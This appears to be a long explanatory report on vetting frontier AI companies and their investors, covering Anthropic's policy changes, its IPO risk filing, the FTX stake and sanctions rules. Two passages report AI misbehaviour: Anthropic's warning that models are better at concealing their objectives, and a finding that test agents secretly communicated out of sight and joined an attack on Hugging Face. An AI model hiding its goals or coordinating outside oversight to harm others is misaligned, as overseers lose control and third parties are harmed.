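Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are too. The argument has some force, but every competitor can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet.

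People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't match them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change a broken promise that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both views can be right, since an investor who read the policy closely in 2023 would have known that the promise was revocable, and an employee who joined because of it may still feel misled.

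The February change became an issue again just before Anthropic's stock market listing. On November 18, 2026, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the change, and signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted faster AI development, so they can't all have wanted the same policy. The signatures show that Anthropic has a reputational problem, but an investor can judge the change itself from the policy documents.

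In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI progress. Its policy defines this as progress at twice the rate the company would otherwise expect, plausibly because AI is automating research. Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, complete ambitious security projects, assess its models' alignment and publish risk reports for outside review. Investors can then check for evidence of each of these.

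The wording of each item matters. Anthropic promises to complete research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it lists having enough protection to stop them from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the industry. If Anthropic crosses the threshold without that protection, the policy does not require it to stop.

Investors should also look for promises that someone other than the company can enforce. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy, and uses separate documents of this kind for its legal duties. The compliance framework is the better starting point for an investor who wants to know what the company must do. A promise in the charter or in an investor's contract would also be harder to withdraw than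 one in a policy the company can rewrite.

### Can staff speak?

Saniger allegedly hid Nate's automation rate from most employees and told those who knew it to keep quiet. Interviews with former staff might have uncovered the call centre, but only if they felt free to talk. Shultz worked at Theranos and once used a fake name to contact regulators. In the same October interview, he called the non-disclosure agreements that many AI workers sign overbearing and likely illegal, and said whistleblowing in AI is hard because few laws govern the field.

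His warning is a good reason to read the agreements, but it doesn't show that any particular one is unlawful. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. An investor can ask for the standard employment, departure and settlement agreements and have a lawyer check that they allow reports to regulators. The investor should also find out what happens to the shares of someone who refuses to sign. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit papers, former employees could lose their vested equity if they wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

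A company's conduct can deter people from speaking up as much as its contracts do. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about safety researchers it had fired. Constantin, citing The Wall Street Journal, notes that OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones for chats on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason for the firings, but an investor should ask what it was and also speak to the researchers.

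A researcher quit Anthropic in September, publicly warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). This is some evidence that people at Anthropic can criticise the industry in public, but weaker evidence that they can disclose a specific safety failure. An investor who interviews former staff should choose some of them independently, because a company is unlikely to suggest its harshest critics as references.

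### What could the company owe?

A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length of the section isn't a measure of danger, because companies have a legal reason to list almost every risk: shareholders can't easily complain later about one they read about before buying. Investors can learn more by separating disputes that have already begun from events that might happen.

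In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic also disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Investors can use court records and letters from regulators to check where each of these matters stands.

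This dispute also shows that keeping a commitment can cost investors money. Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Investors should find out about such limits before buying, and even those who value them should expect the company to lose some contracts.

Catastrophic accidents are much harder to price. Anthropic warns that its models could take harmful actions without human intervention, and that the worst outcomes would cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. An investor can at least check the limits and exclusions in the company's insurance policies. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, so damage beyond the company's assets and insurance would fall on other people. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to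 investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. An investor who cares about those risks needs sources other than the prospectus.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an accident that July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The court hasn't found OpenAI liable. But OpenAI's record of earlier incidents, any warnings its staff gave before the test and its insurer's response are now relevant to anyone buying its shares. If staff warned of this kind of attack and managers went ahead anyway, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

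### What outsiders can't verify

Even a large investor can't confirm from documents that a company protects its models from theft, or that an unreleased model behaves as the company describes. Anthropic's managers may not know everything either, because the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. The company warned investors that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

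Independent evaluators can test models and examine internal records that investors never see. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Those details would help an investor judge whether OpenAI had lost control of one test or had a wider problem containing its agents.

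Anthropic commits to at least one disinterested outside review of its risk reports once it crosses the threshold for AI-driven progress. Mowshowitz also expects it to host evaluators inside the company, even though it won't slow development unilaterally. Both would give investors better evidence than Anthropic's own assurances, but evaluators see only what the company shows them, and the published reports will have redactions. The case of Builder.ai's auditor is a reason to ask who chose and pays the evaluator. Investors should also ask which models and records the evaluator examined, and whether it can publish bad results without the company's permission.

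## The FTX investment in Anthropic

The doubts in Anthropic's second funding round were about its largest investor, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Companies he controlled supplied about $500 million of the $580 million raised, or 86%. Some of his former colleagues had been calling him dishonest since 2018, three years before Anthropic took his money. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

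### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay founded the trading firm Alameda Research in the fall of 2017. Mac Aulay had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The founders planned to give half of Alameda's profits to the movement's causes. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that the firm's early money also came from the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's Series A, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

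Within months, Alameda's staff couldn't say how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried didn't separate its own capital from the money it traded with. "It was all one pool," she said. Early executives also believed he had agreed to hold 40% of the firm but then registered himself as its sole owner.

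In April 2018, the rest of Alameda Research's management team offered to buy out Sam Bankman-Fried if he resigned as chief executive. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They also wrote that they didn't trust him to meet investors alone. He refused, so the four other managers resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left.

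Around the same time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three senior people in the movement, according to four people who knew about the conversations. One was William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The concerns were about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his takeover of Alameda's ownership and his relationships with subordinates. People familiar with the discussions said the leaders played the concerns down as a typical startup squabble or "he said-she said". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation, and Karnofsky didn't respond to them.

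By the end of 2018, senior members of the effective altruism movement were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried belonged on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He left the board in 2019, and the centre hasn't explained why. The dispute became public only after FTX failed, through reports such as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

The people who heard these warnings had some reason to hesitate. The accusers had just lost a power struggle, and some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier internal politics. But half a company rarely quits over one person's grudge, and documents could confirm or refute the accusations about ownership and accounting. Still, none of the accusers alleged a specific crime or expected fraud on the scale of FTX, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after most of these conversations.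 A careful listener could have concluded that Bankman-Fried's numbers were unreliable, but could not have known from the warnings that he would take customers' deposits.

### October 2021: $500 million for 13.56%

Bankman-Fried started the exchange FTX in the spring of 2019, while he was still running the trading firm Alameda. An exchange holds its customers' deposits, and a trading firm bets its own or borrowed money. Someone who controls both can let the trading firm bet the deposits, so outsiders need proof that the two firms are separate.

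Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, citing The New York Times. Both men worried about the risks of powerful AI.

Reports disagree about the date of the investment. Blockworks' *Could FTX's Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* gives April 2022, while most others say 2021. The bankruptcy filings, as reported by Unchained, settle the date by showing that an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay paid the $500 million in October 2021. Anthropic announced the round six months later, on April 29, 2022, the same day SiliconANGLE published *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*.

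Reports also differ on who paid. Anthropic named the lead investor as Bankman-Fried, whom it described as the chief executive of FTX. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The Most Regrettable Investment in History", 2026), he invested through Alameda. This matters because FTX held its customers' deposits. Anyone checking the source of funds would have needed to know which company was paying and where it got the money.

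FTX's $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic, which implies a post-money valuation of about $3.7 billion. By January 2024, later funding rounds had reduced the stake to 7.84% on a fully diluted basis, although FTX hadn't sold any shares.

The other investors in the round were Tallinn, Jim McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues: Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. Their investments brought the share of the round that depended on Bankman-Fried's circle above 86%. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced the round, and it hadn't yet released Claude. The $500 million was four times what it had raised in its Series A.

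### What Anthropic could have found out

Much of what people now know about Bankman-Fried came out only after FTX collapsed, so it's easy to overstate how obvious the danger was in 2021. The table separates what an outsider could have learned then from what only insiders knew.

| Fact | Who could have known in October 2021 | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda | anyone who looked | before the investment |
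| Alameda's managers and half its staff had left after a dispute over his conduct | former staff and people they had told | after the collapse |
| Many FTX companies had never held a board meeting | an investor who asked for minutes | November 2022 |
| FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of its liquidation system | a few insiders | November 2022 |
| FTX customers' money was paying for investments | a few insiders | after the collapse, with testimony in October 2023 |

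Anthropic was unusually well placed to learn about the 2018 split. Tallinn, already one of its main investors, had lent money to Alameda, although TIME doesn't list him among the people who received the warnings. Karnofsky, who reportedly did receive them, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. TIME doesn't report that he passed them on to her or to anyone else at the company. Even without help from either man, Anthropic could have looked for people who had left Alameda and asked them why they left.

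Bankman-Fried's friends would have described him very differently. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, he asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" Organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund that year. The former managers weren't neutral either, but they had worked with the accounts and had nothing to gain from his donations.

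A request for board minutes might have exposed the missing meetings as well. Anthropic was selling shares to FTX, not investing in it, so it may not have occurred to anyone there to ask. Eric Schmidt, one of Anthropic's first investors, told Kantrowitz in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that investors at that stage have "essentially no data" and must decide based on the people. Anthropic had much more information available for judging Bankman-Fried, because FTX was an operating business with accounts, licences and former employees.

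The misuse of deposits was much harder to find. Temasek finished its eight months of checks on FTX in the same month that Bankman-Fried bought his Anthropic shares, and it missed the fraud. A 40-person research company couldn't reasonably have expected to do better. But it could have found good reasons to doubt Bankman-Fried's word, which would have justified more questions about his money.

### Red flags and non-voting shares

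Amodei told Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety. But Amodei said there were enough red flags to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. He said Bankman-Fried's later behaviour was "much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

Amodei gave this account more than two years after the collapse, when he had an obvious interest in appearing cautious, and he doesn't say what the red flags were. But the terms of the deal support his account. An investor who supplies 86% of a round can usually get a board seat, and Spark Capital got board representation when it led Anthropic's next, smaller round. Anthropic must have had a reason to offer Bankman-Fried less, even if that reason was partly a general wish to keep outsiders from controlling the company.

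The terms protected Anthropic's independence. Bankman-Fried couldn't vote on its decisions, and without a board seat, he had no director's right to question managers or see board papers. When prosecutors charged him, Anthropic didn't have to remove him from its board. The administrators who took over his shares didn't get a seat, and neither did the people who bought the shares from them.

But these terms did not address where the money came from. Customers whose deposits paid for the shares lost the same amount whether or not the shares carried votes. Whether Anthropic's response was adequate therefore depends on what worried Amodei. Taking away Bankman-Fried's vote was sensible if Amodei thought he was reckless or would meddle. But if Amodei thought he might be dishonest, there was also reason to ask whose money it was. Anthropic could have asked Clifton Bay for its accounts and for proof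 that the $500 million came from trading profits rather than a loan from the exchange. In Kantrowitz's report, Amodei describes the terms of the deal but not the source of the money.

Bankman-Fried might have answered such questions with a convincing lie, as he did with larger investors. But if he had been evasive, or had produced accounts that no independent auditor had seen, Anthropic could have delayed or refused the investment. Asking would have taken a few weeks at most, which is little time for a payment of this size.

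Anthropic also had reasons not to examine its investor too closely. Amodei had led the development of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so other investors would probably have offered him money, but they might have offered less and demanded votes or a board seat. For founders who wanted to protect a safety mission, a rich investor who shared their concerns and asked for no control was close to ideal. Such an investor is also easy to accept without much checking because he seems to have little power to do harm.

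The Centre for Effective Altruism had a similar arrangement. Bankman-Fried left its board in 2019, and his fund later gave it $13.9 million. When an organisation has doubts about a funder, keeping them off the board can make those doubts seem resolved, even when the money creates a separate risk.

### The collapse and the trial

In November 2022, a CoinDesk report raised doubts about FTX's finances, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them because about $8 billion was missing, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". The SEC later alleged that there was no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' funds and Alameda's own. Bouscal's description of Alameda in 2018 was very similar, except that by 2022 the mixed funds included FTX customers' deposits.

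Fortune (2023) reported that three members of Bankman-Fried's inner circle testified at his trial in October 2023 that FTX had illegally taken customers' money and spent it on luxury property, political donations and venture investments. Two of them, Ellison and Singh, had taken part in the Anthropic round. Prosecutors also planned to present evidence that stolen customer money had paid for the Anthropic shares, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ*.

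By then the shares had become valuable. Amazon had announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and prosecutors expected the defence to argue that customers might get their money back. They asked the judge to keep Anthropic's current value out of the trial, arguing that Bankman-Fried could not defend himself by saying he had expected his investments to earn enough to repay what he stole. Taking someone else's money to invest exposes them to a risk they never agreed to, even if the investment succeeds.

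On November 2, 2023, the jury found Sam Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Testimony and the prosecutors' case provide strong evidence that the Anthropic investment was made with customers' money, but the jurors didn't have to decide where each dollar of it came from.

### Who bought the shares

FTX's shares in Anthropic became part of its bankruptcy estate, the assets that administrators sell to repay creditors. Ray's team first tried to sell the stake in June 2023, but paused the sale after bidders spent months on due diligence, according to cryptonewz (2024). It tried again in early February 2024 and asked the court for a quick decision. The estate wanted to benefit from investors' enthusiasm for AI and to sell before another funding round diluted its stake further. Its lawyers proposed an auction or private sales, and they blacked out their target price so that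 bidders wouldn't simply offer that amount, The Block reported.

A group of FTX customers objected, arguing that FTX had never owned the shares because it had bought them with money embezzled from customers' deposits. If a court had agreed, those customers could have claimed the whole gain instead of sharing it with other creditors. A long dispute would also have left nearly 8% of Anthropic without a settled owner while the company was trying to raise more money.

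At a hearing on February 22, 2024, the customers agreed to let the sale go ahead, and the estate agreed that the customers could later claim the proceeds. FTX's lawyer, Andy Dietderich, said the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to repay any group that won such a claim, according to Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024). Judge John Dorsey approved the sale the same day. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* noted that the price was uncertain, because one report valued Anthropic at $15 billion and another at $18 billion.

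In March the estate filed to sell about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. It agreed to pay nearly $500 million for 16 million shares, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity bought just over $44 million worth. The estate sold the rest later in 2024 for about $452 million.

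| Date | What happened | Value of FTX's shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | FTX subsidiary buys 13.56% | $500 million |
| January 2024 | later rounds have diluted the stake to 7.84% | $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion |
| March 2024 | estate agrees to sell about two-thirds | $884 million for that part |
| Later in 2024 | estate sells the remainder | $452 million for that part |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares | over $30 billion, had FTX kept them all |

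The estate received about $1.34 billion for its Anthropic shares, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent this whole amount, but the March filing shows that Jane Street was one of several buyers and that the Abu Dhabi company bought far more. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, also bought shares. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property group DAMAC, bought $50 million of them.

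Huxiu counts 44.5 million shares in the original stake, so both sales were at about $30 a share, compared with the $11.23 that FTX had paid. (The 2026 value is so much higher partly because Anthropic must have split its shares since then. At the listing price of $83, 44.5 million shares would be worth only $3.7 billion.)

Anthropic did not seek out most of these shareholders. It ruled out Saudi buyers, but a state-linked company from Abu Dhabi still became a large shareholder because FTX had failed and its administrators needed cash. A board that accepts a doubtful funder should assume that someone else may one day own those shares, and negotiate its rights over a resale before it takes the money.

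### How much of the good outcome was luck?

The administrators had good reason to sell the stake in 2024, though Bankman-Fried now complains that they sold too early. With hindsight, they gave up more than $30 billion. At the time, they were holding a large stake in an unlisted company on behalf of people who had already waited more than a year for their money. Keeping it would have meant betting customers' repayments on another fast-growing startup, and FTX had been valued at $32 billion in early 2022 and gone bankrupt before the end of that year.

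The timing helped the estate a great deal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and investors rushed into AI. If the sale had gone ahead in June 2023, it would have come before Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised up to $2 billion. Bidders spent months on due diligence, and that delay may have brought FTX's creditors hundreds of millions of dollars more.

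The FTX estate needed Anthropic to grow in value to recover the $500 million investment. Later investors had diluted the stake to 7.84%, so Anthropic had to be worth about $6.4 billion for the estate to break even. At the 2021 valuation of $3.7 billion, the stake would have brought in $290 million, a loss of $210 million. At $1 billion, it would have brought in $78 million.

The sale of the shares funded only part of what customers got back. Even before the sale, the estate had almost five times as much cash as the shares brought in, and rising crypto prices had increased the value of its other assets. The estate calculated customers' claims at the low crypto prices of November 2022, so "repaid in full" meant repaid at those prices. A customer whose bitcoin had since doubled in price received its November 2022 value in dollars.

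Anthropic could have fared far worse if FTX's stake had lost value. The FTX estate filed about a dozen lawsuits to recover billions of dollars from FTX insiders and companies that had done business with FTX. FTX had bought a Swiss firm for more than $376 million and turned it into its European branch. The estate claimed that Bankman-Fried had massively overpaid and sued the firm's former owners for at least $323.5 million. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* reports that the estate later agreed to settle, with two of the former owners buying the business back for $32.7 million. The article adds that rising crypto prices and the growing value of the Anthropic stake had made such lawsuits less urgent.

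If Anthropic's shares had become nearly worthless, the estate would have had reason to make the same argument against Anthropic, that FTX had paid far too much for shares in a 40-person company without a product. Anthropic could have replied that other investors in the round had accepted the price. But those investors supplied at most 14% of the money, and two of them worked for Bankman-Fried, so their acceptance would have been weaker evidence of a fair price than that of several large, independent buyers.

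Anthropic might well have won such a case, but it would have had to fight it while raising money from new investors, after spending much of the $500 million on computing power and salaries. Few would have wanted to put money into a struggling company that might have to hand much of it to FTX's creditors. Anthropic avoided this mainly because its value rose so quickly, which nobody could have counted on when Bankman-Fried's money arrived in October 2021.

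## Finding out who the investor is

FTX paid for its Anthropic shares through a subsidiary named Clifton Bay. Anthropic already knew that Bankman-Fried was behind the money. But a company often starts with little more than a name like Clifton Bay, and has to find out which people or government it would be dealing with.

### From a name to an owner

A board can ask its lawyers to take five steps before it signs anything:

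1. Get the exact legal name, registration number and home country of the entity that will buy the shares, and of the entity that will send the money if it's a different one.
2. Ask who owns and who controls that entity, then ask the same about each owner, until every line ends in a living person, a state or a listed company that nobody controls.
3. Wherever a fund or SPV appears, ask who its limited partners are.
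4. Screen every name against sanctions lists.
5. Record what nobody could trace, how much of the money it covers, and why.

Tracing the owners usually takes the longest. An investor may supply an ownership chart, but the company should get extracts from official registers itself where they exist, for the same reason that GameOn's investors needed their own contact at the bank. People can control an entity without owning shares in it. With a trust, the lawyers need to ask who put the assets in, who manages them, who benefits and who can replace the managers.

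Venture funds often treat their limited partners' names as confidential. As a compromise, a company can ask the fund to name every limited partner above a set share, say 5%, plus anyone with unusual rights, such as a seat on the fund's advisory committee or access to information about the companies it backs. The fund can confirm in writing that it has identified and screened the rest. Temasek relied on written confirmations from FTX and lost its money, so a company should accept them only for holdings too small to matter.

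Screening should cover directors and negotiators as well as owners. Many names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the lawyers also need dates of birth. They should repeat the screening before each instalment because governments often add names to their lists.

The board should stop the deal if a sanctioned person owns or controls the investor, if the investor refuses to identify its beneficial owner, or if someone has forged an ownership document. Refusing to name an owner may be legal, but the board cannot know whether that owner is under sanctions, and no contract term can make up for that. A slow or incomplete answer is only a red flag, and the lawyers should ask again.

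### The 50% rule in numbers

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American sanctions. When it adds a person to its main list, Americans must block that person's property, which means they can't transfer it, pay it out or otherwise deal in it without OFAC's permission.

A sanctioned person's companies may not be on the list, so checking names against it isn't enough. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), an entity is blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly.

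| Who owns what | How the rule counts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked person owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B | A is blocked, so all of its 50% of B counts | A and B are both blocked |
| Two blocked people own 25% each of company C | 25% + 25% = 50% | C is blocked |
| A blocked person owns 40% of company D, and nobody else who owns it is blocked | 40% is below 50% | D is not blocked, but remains a red flag |

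The rule applies one level at a time, so in the first case a lawyer who multiplied 50% by 50% to get 25% would wrongly clear company B. If B offered an AI company $100 million, the AI company would have to refuse all of it, even though the sanctioned person's economic share would be only $25 million.

Because the rule adds holdings together, small owners matter too. Banks commonly ask only about owners of 25% or more. That question would not identify five blocked people who own 10% each, although their combined 50% makes the entity blocked.

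The same arithmetic helps a board decide how much untraced ownership it can tolerate. Suppose its lawyers trace 10% of a fund to blocked people and can't trace another 42%. The blocked share could be as high as 52%, so they can't rule out that the fund is blocked. If they reduce the untraced share to 15% without finding more blocked owners, the blocked share can't exceed 25%.

Company D may still be a bad funder. OFAC advises caution with an entity when a blocked person holds a significant minority stake in it or controls it by other means, because OFAC may later sanction the entity too. Americans also can't deal with a blocked person through an intermediary, so the AI company would break the law if the 40% owner was really making the deal. And if he bought another 10% of D after it invested, the AI company would have a blocked investor.

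### What GVA Capital knew

GVA Capital is a San Francisco venture firm that invests in AI and robotics, among other fields. In June 2025, OFAC (2025) fined it $215,988,868, mostly for managing an investment on behalf of Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch.

GVA's senior managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France at least twice in 2016, once using his private plane. They showed him prototypes from an American company, and he agreed to invest. His nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, then negotiated the details on behalf of "the Investor", and GVA understood that this meant Kerimov. In September, Prosperity Investments, a partnership in Guernsey, sent $20 million to GVA Auto, a Delaware SPV that GVA had set up for the deal.

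The violations began after OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion, which wrongly concluded that Prosperity wasn't blocked because no sanctioned person nominally owned 50% or more of it. Prosperity belonged to Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust that held Kerimov's American assets, and OFAC found that he still had an interest in it. The opinion did warn GVA that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly.

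GVA then made or attempted four prohibited deals:

| Date | What GVA did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | signed a transfer of Prosperity's interest to its parent company in the British Virgin Islands | $18.5 million |
| June 2019 | tried to sell the interest, and sent Gadzhiev the terms before the trust's official representative saw them | $20 million |
| August 2020 | tried to sell it together with two other investments | $50 million |
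| April and May 2021 | tried to distribute the shares after the American company had gone public | at least $18.5 million |

These amounts add up to $107 million, and OFAC's penalty for the four deals was twice that, $214 million. The remaining $2 million or so was for GVA's response to a subpoena. GVA handed over about 173 documents, certified that its answer was complete, and produced about 1,300 more roughly two years later. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the total was the legal maximum and OFAC's largest fine since its 2023 settlement with the crypto exchange Binance, and that the penalty notice isn't an admission of wrongdoing by GVA.

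Screening Kerimov's name in 2016 would have found nothing, since OFAC sanctioned him about 19 months after he invested. It didn't sanction Gadzhiev until November 2022. The American company could have learned who was behind GVA Auto only by asking GVA, whose managers had met Kerimov. A company that accepts money from an SPV should therefore require the SPV's manager to name the investors and to report at once if any of them is sanctioned.

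### Why a stake below 50% may not be safe

In March 2026, OFAC published new guidance on sham transactions, in which a sanctioned person appears to give up property but secretly keeps an interest in it. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the seven red flags in the guidance:

- terms that make no commercial sense
- a transfer to relatives or close associates
- no clear purpose
- needlessly complex structures involving high-risk countries
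- the sanctioned person's continued involvement
- a transfer close to the date of the sanctions
- evasive answers about that person's role

No single red flag is conclusive, and OFAC expects companies to weigh all the circumstances. Davis Polk objects that this undermines the 50% rule, which had given companies a clear test based on ownership alone. It argues that OFAC now seems willing to treat an entity as blocked because a sanctioned person can direct it or benefit from it. The firm adds that OFAC doesn't explain how to resolve a red flag, although many have innocent causes. For example, a sale close to the date sanctions take effect is a red flag, but an owner who genuinely sells their stake because of sanctions will probably sell around then.

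The objection is reasonable, and it matters most to banks and fund managers who already hold someone's property and could be wrong either to freeze it or to release it. An AI company that hasn't yet taken the money has an easier choice. If it has other investors waiting, it can decline without proving that the funder is blocked. Boards should treat 50% as the point where they must refuse, and shouldn't assume anything lower is acceptable.

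### Warning signs from US counter-intelligence

Sanctions lists don't include every investor who might want to steal technology. In July 2024 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a US government agency, and three partner agencies warned startups about such investors in a joint bulletin. Three of the five warning signs in NCSC's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) concern who the investor is:

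- complex ownership, such as shell companies with no real purpose or several entities run by the same people
- investments through intermediaries in the US or other countries
- foreign investors who are limited partners in American or other funds, since some of them can influence decisions or see company data

The other two concern how the investor behaves. In one, the investor asks for sensitive data before investing, and may never intend to invest. In the other, the investor targets struggling companies and offers cash in return for their technology.

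NCSC describes a British firm that agreed to a takeover by a Chinese investor and began handing over technology in exchange for part of the price. The investor then abandoned the deal, and the firm faced bankruptcy. Other firms in the United States and Europe have alleged that Chinese investors withdrew their offers after getting proprietary data during due diligence.

The bulletin doesn't estimate how often this happens, and it says that some of these signs are also routine legal tactics. Many honest funds use offshore companies, and every serious investor asks for data. A board therefore can't use the signs to tell which investors are hostile, but they are a good reason to establish who an investor is first. A frontier AI company can share its accounts and customer contracts in stages, and it doesn't have to give any investor access to model files. If an investor wants detailed training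 methods before it will name its owners, the board can easily decide to refuse.

NCSC also recommends researching the laws of the investor's home country, because those laws may require the investor to share data with its government. This duty could apply even to a private investor with no state shareholder, and an ownership chart won't show it.

### What US law makes others check

Banks must run anti-money-laundering programmes, but many investment advisers don't yet have to, so a board can't assume that the law has made a venture firm identify its limited partners. A US rule would require registered advisers, and many venture firms that are exempt from full registration, to set up such programmes and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency responsible for the rule, has postponed it from January 2026 to January 1, 2028 (FinCEN, 2025).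 The agency also plans to revisit the rule's scope, so the final duties may be narrower.

Sanctions law already applies to these firms, as the GVA case showed, but a firm can comply with it and still know little about how its limited partners made their money.

An American company's owners are also hard to look up. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted all companies formed in the US, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. Even before that, the register wasn't open to the public. Delaware, where GVA set up its SPV, doesn't publish the owners of such entities either. A company checking an American SPV therefore depends mostly on documents from the investor, and the owners of a fund from a country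 with a public register can be easier to check.

### How the owners change after the deal

Even a perfect check at closing covers only the first owner. Employees and early investors often want to sell before a company goes public, and a busy secondary market now serves them. Buyers can get a direct or indirect stake in several ways.

| Route | What the buyer gets | Whose name is on the cap table |
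|---|---|---|
| Approved resale | the shares themselves | the buyer's |
| SPV | part of a vehicle that holds shares, or that has a contract with someone who does | the vehicle's or the original holder's |
| Forward contract | a promise to deliver shares, or their value, later | the original holder's |
| Token | a digital claim that tracks the shares, often through a vehicle or contract | the vehicle's or the original holder's |

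An SPV can spare a company from dealing with 50 small investors separately, but the finance newsletter OnlyCFO warns about SPVs stacked in layers, with fees at each layer. The company may know the manager of the SPV on its cap table, but that manager may know only the manager of the next SPV.

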